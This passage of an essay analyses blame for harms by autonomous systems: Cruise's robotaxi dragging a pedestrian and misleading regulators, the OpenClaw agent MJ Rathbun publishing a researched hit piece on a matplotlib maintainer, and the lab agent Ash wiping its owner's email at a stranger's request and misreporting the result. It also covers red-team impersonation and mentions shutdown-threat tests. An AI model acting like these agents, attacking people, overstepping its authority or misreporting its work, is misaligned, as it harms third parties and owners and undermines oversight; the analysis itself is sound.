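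Cruise (2024) published a review of the crash by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for both, and the public version of the annex is heavily redacted. *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024) objects that neither is accurate or complete. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The parts that reflect badly on Cruise are therefore the most convincing.

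### Nine seconds at Fifth and Market

At 9:29 pm the Cruise car and a Nissan were side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over the hood and roof and fell into the next lane. Exponent reconstructed the timing from the Cruise car's data.

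| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman; the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car began to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
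| 3.8 | A wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software registered a mismatch in wheel speeds and began to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Without that mismatch, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

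Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect, and she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its own lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed. It is reasonable to expect faster reactions than a human's from companies that advertise them. Still, any fault in the first impact is small compared with what came next.

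### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, with the aim of minimising danger and disruption. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. To locate the impact, the software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects. But the woman was lying so low and so close that the car's laser sensors could pick up only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact and chose to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because its map was wrong about where the lane ended, the software did not accept the spot as a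 place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite misjudging the impact.

The software had also stopped tracking her as a pedestrian, but this did not affect the pullover, because after a collision it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person. The car therefore set off again with the software treating what it had hit as a person. Cruise's rules allowed this a twentieth of a second after stopping, as long as the impact seemed to be on the side. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed. Apart from the errors about the impact and the map, the car was following its configuration.

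The car had recorded plenty of evidence that something was wrong. It had begun tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, and one of its cameras recorded the Nissan hitting her. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of the left-side camera while the car dragged her. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

Exponent writes that an alert driver would have known there had been "an impact of some sort" and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver might not have known where the woman was, but this uncertainty would have been a reason to get out and look. Cruise's software acted on its best estimate of what had happened, without waiting for a person to check it.

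Remote staff in Arizona could have checked very quickly what had happened. They connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. According to notes of a later interview, one of them saw the woman thrown onto the hood and heard the bumps. If the car had waited for them, they would probably have kept it where it was.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to update its collision detection. Cruise says the car would have stayed still with this update. It did not explain in the recall notice whether the update locates impacts better or keeps the car still whenever it may have hit a person. The second change would be safer, because it would still work when the sensors were wrong.

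### Four possible culprits

San Francisco police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault", for failing to yield and for fleeing after injuring someone. They also cited the pedestrian for a traffic violation. Quinn Emanuel correctly says the accident would never have happened without the hit-and-run driver. The driver is to blame for the pedestrian's first injuries and for leaving her in the road, and could have foreseen that the next car might hit her. But few people would expect a car that had already stopped to start again with a person under it, so the injuries from that are mainly Cruise's responsibility.

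Nobody at Cruise chose the perception error, but occasional mistakes about the position of someone on the ground were predictable. The car's own body hid the woman from its sensors, and engineers know that sensors have blind spots close to a car and beneath it. The people who made pedestrians' safety depend on the car locating them correctly are more to blame than whoever wrote the tracking code.

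Those people include the authors of the default, who decided that the car could move by itself after hitting a person.

They also include whoever approved the software for use without a driver. Cruise didn't search its driving records and run extensive simulations to find out how often the problem could recur until after the crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says this took about three weeks. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million, so Cruise could fairly say that road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. That is a good reason to simulate people lying in front of the car before removing the human drivers. The risk would also have grown as the company expanded, and it was exploring several new cities. By Cruise's estimate, a fleet driving 100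 million miles a year would have one to ten such collisions annually.

Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver could have stopped the car from dragging the pedestrian, and might have slowed down when she got stuck in the road. Cruise's cars had already got in the way of emergency crews many times, which he considers ample warning. Safety drivers can be distracted, as Uber's crash in Arizona showed, but even one looking at a phone would probably have noticed the car running somebody over.

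By the morning of 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". Cruise kept its fleet running with the same collision software until California suspended its permits on 24 October, and it paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Cruise was probably negligent before the crash, but if a car had dragged a second person during those three weeks, the company would have been close to reckless.

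### A good rule with a missing exception

Cruise could defend its default by arguing that pulling over usually reduces harm. A car stopped in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance, and at night another driver may run into it. Less than two months before the crash, a line of stalled Cruise cars had clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach. Koopman suspects that criticism of such episodes influenced the design. Companies still face pressure to keep roads clear. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports a new penalty for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

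The default should be judged by its results in collisions with people, not in all collisions. Many collisions are scrapes with other vehicles, after which it makes sense to clear the road. Cruise's software already distinguished vehicles from people, so Cruise could have written a stricter rule for collisions with people. Suppose someone ends up under the car in only one of fifty such collisions. Pulling over immediately every time would then prevent forty-nine short obstructions and drag one person along the road. Few people would accept that, particularly when a remote worker can look through the cameras within seconds. California's 30-minute limit leaves plenty of time for that check.

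A rule's good average results excuse its writers when nobody could have written a better rule. A seat belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car, but its makers are not to blame, because a belt loose enough to prevent that would let many more people die.

Cruise could have used a better rule, and had already written part of it. The car was supposed to stay still after a frontal collision with a person, so the engineers knew that moving could be dangerous, but they did not allow for the software mistaking a frontal collision for a side collision. They needed to foresee only that people often end up on the ground when a car hits them, and that the sensors work badly there. They did not need to foresee a woman being thrown over a Nissan, a scenario Cruise staff later called an "insane hypothetical", saying it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash.

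The engineers might fairly reply that nobody can list every exception, and that each new one makes the software more complicated and may cause failures of its own. But that is also a reason why Cruise should not have relied on a list of exceptions. People often give each other rules with gaps. A driving instructor who tells a learner to clear the road after a minor bump can assume that the learner will look under the car if someone might be there. Cruise could not assume this of its collision software, so it needed to add the missing check some other way, for example by making the car wait for the remote staff.

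So a good general rule does not excuse the people who wrote it if they could have foreseen the kind of exception that arose, could reasonably have guarded against it, and had no reason to expect whoever followed the rule to notice it. Cruise's default meets all three conditions. The landlord who set the heating timetable has a slightly better excuse, because an agent that can read a tenant's message might reasonably seem able to act on it.

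### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise also misled its regulators on 3 October. This was a separate wrong, because it could not have caused the injury on 2 October. Cruise would still be to blame for the dragging if it had been honest with them.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day. The staff who met the regulators planned to "let the video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, although it gave NHTSA the full video on the first day.

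California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) treats the two wrongs as separate grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The fines, by contrast, were all for what Cruise failed to disclose:

- California's utilities commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days, as Claims Journal (2024) reports.
- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.
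- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that suspends the prosecution if Cruise keeps its terms.

Cruise paid just over $2.1 million in fines for its reporting and none for the dragging itself. It reportedly reached a settlement with the injured woman (ABC7 News, *Cruise fined for delaying report on SF robotaxi dragging incident*, 2024). Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

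The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that employees meant to mislead anyone. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that its clients were Cruise and General Motors. The firm's finding about intent now looks too generous, because the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a charge of filing a false record with intent to impede or influence the investigation.

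### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has since had trouble with cars that stop correctly and then move off too soon. In December 2025 it recalled software that could let its cars pass a school bus with flashing red lights after slowing or stopping. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the repair had worked (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

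A company can test a repair carefully and still miss something, so a failed repair is not always negligent. But Waymo can no longer say it did not foresee this kind of mistake, and it now has to show that it tested the repair properly and acted quickly when the violations continued.

Regulators can act before they can prove fault. On 17 November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*).

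The simpler problem with ordinary traffic offences is that a police officer who stops an empty car has no driver to ticket. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes police and states still working out how to penalise the companies. California's Assembly Bill 1777 (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*) lets police cite the manufacturer with a notice of noncompliance, though a notice does not prove that anyone at the company was careless. The law also requires companies to keep their cars out of areas that emergency services have closed off.

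## The coding agent that attacked a volunteer, 2026

Cruise's engineers had written definite rules for what a car should do after a collision, so investigators could identify which rule made it move. An agent's behavior is harder to explain when its operator has given it a personality. In February 2026, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code. It had instructions not to stand down, and also not to be an asshole.

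### How an OpenClaw agent gets its instructions

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a computer and keeps it running. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by a group at Northeastern University that runs several such agents, explains how the software works. Plain text files describe how the agent should behave. SOUL.md contains its personality and values, AGENTS.md its operating rules, and MEMORY.md its notes from earlier sessions. The agent also wakes up about every half hour, or on a schedule, so it keeps working when nobody has messaged it.

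A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so OpenClaw has to supply these files each time. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software builds a new prompt for every run, with a list of tools, a short safety reminder and the text of the files. The model therefore has its personality file in its prompt whenever it decides what to do. OpenClaw warns that the safety reminder is only "advisory". An operator who wants firm limits has to restrict the agent's tools or require approval for its commands.

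The agent can edit the files too. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which new agents start with, tells the agent that the file is "yours to evolve" and asks it to tell the user about any change. Later prompts include these edits, so an agent that adds a line about standing its ground will read that line from then on as part of who it is.

### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, that the maintainers were getting so many poor AI-written contributions that they began to require any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

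Shambaugh had found a small change that would make matplotlib faster and wrote it up as a "good first issue", a task that a project sets aside for newcomers. He says the write-up took him longer than making the change himself would have. MJ Rathbun made the change, measured a 36% speedup and submitted the code. Shambaugh closed the submission and explained that the issue was for human contributors. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

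The agent looked through Shambaugh's record, found that the project had accepted a 25% speedup from him, and wrote about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice. It claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it also searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent published the post on its own website and linked to it under the closed submission. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the accompanying comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

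A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun 2026), is the agent's log of the episode. It has a section called "Counterattack" and a command labelled "Research the target", and its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent then posted an apology, though the attack stayed online. In the apology, the agent wrote that it had "crossed a line" and that someone who thinks a decision is wrong should ask for clarification. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* has a copy of the apology, but the wiki's summary wrongly describes it as an essay about learning to use matplotlib.

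This was a failure of judgment. Shambaugh had told the agent why he closed the submission, and the project's policy was public. A reasonable human contributor might have been annoyed, but would have asked a question or looked for another bug.

The agent gave the right reasons in its apology, but the apology is weak evidence that the agent could have acted on them in the first place. People had already objected to the attack by then, and a language model may write a contrite post after criticism as readily as an indignant one after a rejection.

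Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post. But about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its account. He also wondered how an employer's software would interpret the post when he next applied for a job.

### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces much of their statement. They had set up MJ Rathbun as "an autonomous scientific coder" to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, and thought of it as a kind of social experiment. The agent set its own reminders to check for mentions, look for new projects and answer comments. The operator also told it to build a website and blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. The operator could then read the blog instead of getting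 messages.

They supervised it very little. Most of their messages were five or ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent told them about a comment on one of its submissions, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and says they do not know why the agent wrote it. When the agent reported that people were objecting, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology to Shambaugh, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

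### How much of this anyone can check

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent.

Shambaugh's main evidence that the agent wrote the attack itself comes from its activity on GitHub. He found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. Long posts appeared one after another, faster than a person could have researched and written them. They read like AI writing, whereas the operator's statement is full of spelling mistakes and uses a different kind of apostrophe. A troll would also have been unlikely to apologise and then attack nobody else.

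On the other side, the operator is anonymous, could send the agent messages throughout those 59 hours, and may have wanted attention. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects outsiders did it. He also raises the possibility that a human was posing as the agent, citing a Tsinghua University study's estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

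Most of this evidence counts against an impostor but does little to distinguish between the other two possibilities. A program can work for 59 hours whether or not its operator has sent it a sentence telling it to retaliate. Shambaugh also notes that the operator's copy of SOUL.md matches one that the agent posted, apart from a few missing lines at the end. But the operator could post to the agent's website, so the two copies may have the same author. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well make such an attack on its own, but also that prompting one to do it would be "trivial". A reader named Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Shambaugh's 75% seems reasonable, but the messages and logs that could settle the matter were on the operator's machine.

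How much the operator is to blame depends heavily on whether they ordered the attack. Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario hardly matters, because harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way, and he is right about the danger. But an operator who ordered the attack would be as much to blame as if they had written it themselves, and nobody would need to study the personality file. If the operator's account is true, any blame has to rest on how they set up the agent, how they watched it, and what they did once they knew.

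### A file that pointed both ways

Shambaugh published MJ Rathbun's full SOUL.md. Some of its lines are sharper versions of lines in OpenClaw's template, given here in its July 2026 wording.

| MJ Rathbun's file | OpenClaw's template |
|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone." |
| "Have strong opinions." | "Have opinions." |
| "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." | No equivalent |
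| "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." | "Private things stay private. Period." |
| No equivalent | "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)." |
| No equivalent | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." |

MJ Rathbun's file also told it to "call things out" and to champion free speech. Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent given these instructions and described as a programming god would write a rant about someone who rejected its code.

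However, the file as a whole does not support the attack. The line about not standing down applies "if you're right", and the agent should push back only "when necessary". Shambaugh had not bullied anyone. The line about calling things out adds "Charm over cruelty". The only instruction labeled a rule, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", starts with not being an asshole. A human agent who read this file as agency law requires would have concluded that a researched attack on a volunteer was against that rule.

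On the most natural reading, the agent was not only following its configuration, but the attack was not a random malfunction either. Nine "core truths" make the agent blunt, confident and stubborn, and a few words of slang restrain it. The file does not explain what being an asshole means or when pushing back is necessary, so the model had to decide. MJ Rathbun described the closing of its submission as discrimination. If that had been accurate, the line about not letting humans bully it would have applied, and the post would have looked like self-defence.

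Anyone could check whether the heating agent had followed its timetable, but whether MJ Rathbun followed its file is a matter of degree. The attack fits the character that most of the file describes, but breaks the limit the file sets on that character. The limit is fair evidence that the operator did not want an attack, but much weaker evidence that they took enough care to prevent one.

ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*, which was online by the day of the attack, suggests testing these files by whether a reader can predict the agent's views on new topics. MJ Rathbun's file does well on tone but badly on conduct. Most readers could have predicted a rude reply to a rejection, but they could not have told from the file how far beyond a reply the agent might go.

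OpenClaw's developers encouraged this sort of file. A version of their guide to writing one, from after the attack, gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule, though they also warn operators whose agents reply in public to make sure that "the tone still fits the room". The operator's only correction after the attack was, in effect, to add that rule about professionalism.

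### Who wrote "Don't stand down"

The operator says they do not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. They had connected the agent to Moltbook early on, and it may have picked up ideas there and edited the file. Shambaugh takes this possibility seriously because the template invites agents to edit the file and many of the lines sound like AI writing. He thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent changed some and added others.

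A misspelling counts against the operator, who cannot explain where the free speech line came from. The line goes on to support the "USA 1st ammendment", a mistake that people make far more often than language models do. "Your a scientific programming God!" also looks like a person's work. The agent could have copied a human's mistake, but the operator probably wrote at least part of the free speech line.

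If the agent wrote "Don't stand down" itself, it would not clearly be more to blame than if it had acted on someone else's instruction. A person who resolves never to back down and then treats someone badly cannot use the resolution as an excuse. But MJ Rathbun edited the file because the file contained an instruction to do so, and perhaps after reading other agents' posts, so writing the line might not make its character its own in the sense that Fischer and Ravizza require.

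The operator's better argument is that MJ Rathbun could rewrite its standing instructions while it worked. Andreas Matthias thought it unjust to blame a manufacturer for lifts that had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. In this respect, MJ Rathbun resembles those lifts more than most current agents do.

Matthias, however, was worried about changes that nobody can read, and SOUL.md is about a page of plain English. The operator could have read it every morning, kept dated copies, or withheld the agent's permission to change it. The file also included an instruction to report any edits, so either the agent reported them and the operator paid no attention, or it didn't and the operator had no other check in place. Someone who lets an agent write its own instructions and never reads them has little claim to be excused because of what they contain.

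Reading the file would not always be enough, because an agent might add a line overnight and act on it before anyone reads it. That is a reason to lock the file for agents that can reach the public, or at least to require approval for edits.

### What the operator could have done differently

The operator could have prevented or limited the harm when setting up the agent, while it was running, or after it published the attack. Saying that the AI acted alone does not excuse the operator's conduct at any of these stages, and California no longer accepts it as a legal defence.

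If the operator wrote the combative lines, that was a small fault, since many people like a blunt assistant and the file forbids abuse. But much of the file reads as if the agent would only talk to its operator, when its whole job was to deal with strangers. The missing advice about public actions is more serious. If the February template already contained it, someone removed it. Still, putting it back might not have helped, since Willison quotes a user whose OpenClaw agent ignored an instruction to confirm before acting.

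The permissions were a worse mistake than the wording. The operator ran MJ Rathbun on a sandboxed virtual machine, which is a sealed-off computer simulated inside another, and gave it its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator had evidently thought about what an agent might do wrong, but had not protected the people it would deal with. The agent could immediately publish anything about anyone, under a name that nobody could trace.

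The agent kept telling the operator about comments on its submissions. Each report was a chance to catch a problem early, but the operator usually told it not to ask. Holly Smith would call this a benighting act, because it left the operator ignorant of what the agent was about to do. Reading the agent's blog could not make up for this, because the operator saw the posts only after they were public.

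The operator could have held back posts about named people without spoiling the experiment. They might reply that an experiment in autonomy is worthless if a human keeps stepping in, but they said they wanted to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The maintainers had never agreed to be in an experiment. They had asked for a human who understood each change, and an operator who refused to be consulted could hardly fill that role.

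MJ Rathbun later defended the operator in a comment that Shambaugh considers confused. The agent argued that a boss who corrects an employee only afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. This is backwards, because a boss who urged restraint has at least tried to prevent the harm. The agent also asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. The operator can require approval for its posts, take away its accounts or turn off the machine.

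The operator also weakened the developers' oversight by switching between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Privacy is a decent reason to do this, but it made it harder for any developer to notice a pattern, and nobody outside knows whose model wrote the attack. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a piece when asked through their websites. If ordinary testing would have shown that the model attacks people over a rejected submission, its developer shares the blame.

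The operator's conduct after the attack is the hardest to excuse, because by then they no longer had to predict anything. They learned during those six days, probably near the start, that their agent had publicly attacked a real person. They could have deleted the post, stopped the agent and written to Shambaugh, who had publicly asked the operator to get in touch and offered them anonymity. Instead the agent went on submitting code to other projects. The operator knew what could happen and let the agent keep running, as Cruise's managers did with their fleet for three weeks after the dragging, and that is close to recklessness. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. The agent attacked nobody else, so the operator's worst conduct probably added less harm than their earlier carelessness.

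At about the same time, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article on the attack containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility, as Shambaugh describes. Readers therefore knew whom to blame and could judge whether the response was good enough. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, apologised anonymously and so avoided damage to their own reputation, even though Shambaugh had to defend his.

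### Whether this kind of harm was predictable

Shambaugh quotes a blogger called Theahura, who describes SOUL.md as "a very tame configuration" and points out that nobody told the agent to be malicious. Theahura was warning people about OpenClaw, but the same point is the operator's best defense. People who want a model to misbehave usually have to trick it with elaborate prompts, and this file contains none. OpenClaw had been widely available for only about two weeks, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like this one. Anthropic had reported that models in its tests threatened to reveal an affair to avoid a shutdown, but it called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. A hobbyist could reasonably have expected a rude personality to produce nothing worse than rude comments.

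That defence fails because the operator only had to foresee that the agent might say something nasty or false about a real person in public, not that it would research a volunteer's history and publish a theory about his insecurities. The lesser harm was not hard to predict. Projects turn down unsolicited code all the time, so MJ Rathbun was going to meet rejection. The operator had instructed it to hold strong opinions, push back, answer people without asking first, and blog about its dealings on GitHub. A post about the rejection was therefore part of its job, and only the content went beyond what the operator had asked for. There had also been a milder warning in December 2025, when, as Willison recalls, agents from a project called AI Village pestered well-known open-source developers with unwanted "acts of kindness".

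The personality file was mild, which largely excuses whoever wrote it but does little to excuse whoever stopped watching the agent. If a page of ordinary bravado can lead to a published attack, an operator cannot judge an agent's safety from its personality file and has to look at what the agent does. Few hobbyists had learned this by early February 2026, so the operator was careless before the attack, but probably not reckless.

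By November 2026 OpenClaw had changed its template to tell agents to check before public actions "nobody asked for". MJ Rathbun's operator had asked for frequent blog posts, so an agent with the same request might take even that line as permission to publish.

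## The laboratory agent that disabled its owner's email, 2026

MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, and nobody else could check what they had typed to their agent. In the same month, a lab at Northeastern University ran its own OpenClaw agents and published the logs, with the names of the people involved. One of these agents, Ash, wiped its owner's email setup because somebody else asked it to.

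### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which the lab gave six agents email accounts, storage, access to the chat service Discord, and permission to run any command on their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers sent the agents requests, some friendly and some hostile. The lab encouraged the researchers to try to "break" the agents. Ash and three others ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model, and the other two ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

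The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They say they did not try to estimate failure rates, and they did not write up every failed attack. Ash's reset happened once, with one model, so we cannot infer from it how often a similar agent would do the same.

The lab also went against OpenClaw's security advice that only people the operator trusts should be able to message an agent directly.

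### How one email led to a reset

Ash's operator, or "owner" in the paper, was Chris Wendler, a postdoctoral researcher. His colleague Natalie Shapira asked Ash whether it could keep a secret and emailed it a made-up password. Ash agreed, within limits. It then posted in a public Discord channel that it would "reply silently via email only", which revealed that there was a secret. Shapira told it to delete the email.

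Ash had no way to do this, because its mail program lacked a delete command. Shapira kept pressing. Ash set out its options in a message that Shapira and colleagues reproduce in an appendix. It could reset the whole account, "but this would delete ALL emails, not just one". It could ignore the email, or try again to delete it through a web browser. Or Shapira could delete the email from her own sent folder. Ash called this the cleanest solution, although it would not have removed Ash's copy.

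Shapira asked for the reset. Ash kept looking for other ways, then returned to the reset, calling it "nuclear". She approved it, and approved it again when Ash checked once more. Ash then went ahead without asking Wendler.

The reset removed only the mail setup on Ash's machine, so Ash lost access to the mailbox without deleting the email it had been asked to destroy. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Wendler could still see the email on the website of the provider, ProtonMail. "You broke my toy," he wrote. The lab had struggled to get Ash's email working, and Wendler had to reinstall it by hand.

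### An instruction to ask, but not whom

The landlord's timetable specified exactly what the heating agent should do, and MJ Rathbun's personality file contained conflicting guidance. Ash's configuration seems to have left out what mattered most here, which was whose requests Ash should grant and how much damage it could accept in granting them.

According to the project's website, also titled *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira 2026), the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked". Wendler had a coding agent, Claude Code, build the site from the paper and the logs, so the lab may have worded its instructions differently. If the website's description is roughly right, the mandate covered Shapira's request but set no limit on what Ash could do to satisfy her.

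OpenClaw's standard operating rules in January 2026, when it was called Clawdbot, included "Don't run destructive commands without asking" and "When in doubt, ask". The file containing them, *AGENTS.md*, doesn't specify whom to ask. Wendler and Ash could both edit this file, so Ash's copy may have been different. If it still had those lines, Ash arguably obeyed them, because it twice asked the person who wanted the email gone before it ran a destructive command.

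A human assistant, who has a duty to interpret instructions sensibly, would not need the missing words, because any reasonable person understands that a visitor cannot authorise destroying the boss's email. Employers can leave this unsaid because nearly everyone they hire already knows it.

So it is unclear whether Ash executed its configuration faithfully. The reset fits the mandate to help, but Wendler is unlikely to have meant the mandate to cover it. When a configuration doesn't address authority, the fact that the agent broke no rule is a weak defense. The omission doesn't prove that the operator was careless either. That depends on whether the operator had good reason to expect the agent to act sensibly without instructions on the matter.

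### What the agent lacked

Shapira and colleagues think Ash and the other agents had no "stakeholder model", meaning a coherent picture of whom they serve, who else their actions might affect, and what they owe each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to verify who wrote what.

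That explanation fits another of the paper's cases better than this one. A researcher changed her Discord name to match Wendler's, and Ash accepted her as its owner and let her take over its files. But during the reset, Shapira was using her own name. Ash could tell she was not Wendler without verifying anything, but it failed to treat the difference as important.

The researchers also say that the agents had no "self-model", because they took drastic steps without recognising that a task was beyond them. They use a scale of autonomy from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full) by Reuth Mirsky, one of the paper's authors. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself. At level 3 it can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human before things go wrong. The researchers judge that OpenClaw agents have a level 2 understanding but act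 at level 4, since they can install software, run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

This gap is a useful warning to operators, who set an agent's permissions and can lower them to match its understanding. But Ash doesn't fit level 2 neatly. It recognised that it lacked a tool and that the reset was extreme, and it handed the decision to a human, although it chose the wrong one. An agent needs some idea of who is in charge before it can hand over control properly, so the two missing models are hard to separate.

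The researchers also compare Ash's mistake to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. A program that reasons about actions has to work out what each action changes and what it leaves alone. If a robot carries a tray into the kitchen, the cups on the tray move too, but the walls stay the same colour. This is obvious to people, but early programmers had to write many rules to cover it. In the researchers' comparison, Ash did not work out that wiping the mail program would stop Wendler from using it.

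This explanation is partly right. Ash never mentioned Wendler's loss, and it wrongly believed that a local reset would delete the email at the provider. But it had warned Shapira that the reset would delete everything, and it went ahead expecting more destruction than followed, so an inability to foresee side effects cannot fully explain what it did. The researchers also describe the agent as following "the owner's instructions" in this comparison, although the request came from Shapira. Even with perfect foresight, Ash would have needed to recognise that the decision was Wendler's.

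The paper also compares Ash to people who do harm because they are overconfident in their own moral judgment. The main evidence is a post that Ash published on Moltbook a day later, after Wendler asked it to summarise the previous day. Ash wrote that "Nuclear options work" and congratulated itself on refusing harmful requests. But during the conversation, Ash had suggested gentler options and asked twice for confirmation, which does not look like overconfidence. Like MJ Rathbun's apology, the post is weak evidence of what caused the earlier act.

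### Five candidates for fault

Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, its owner, the developers of the OpenClaw framework, and the model provider. They leave the question open, but the facts they report partly answer it.

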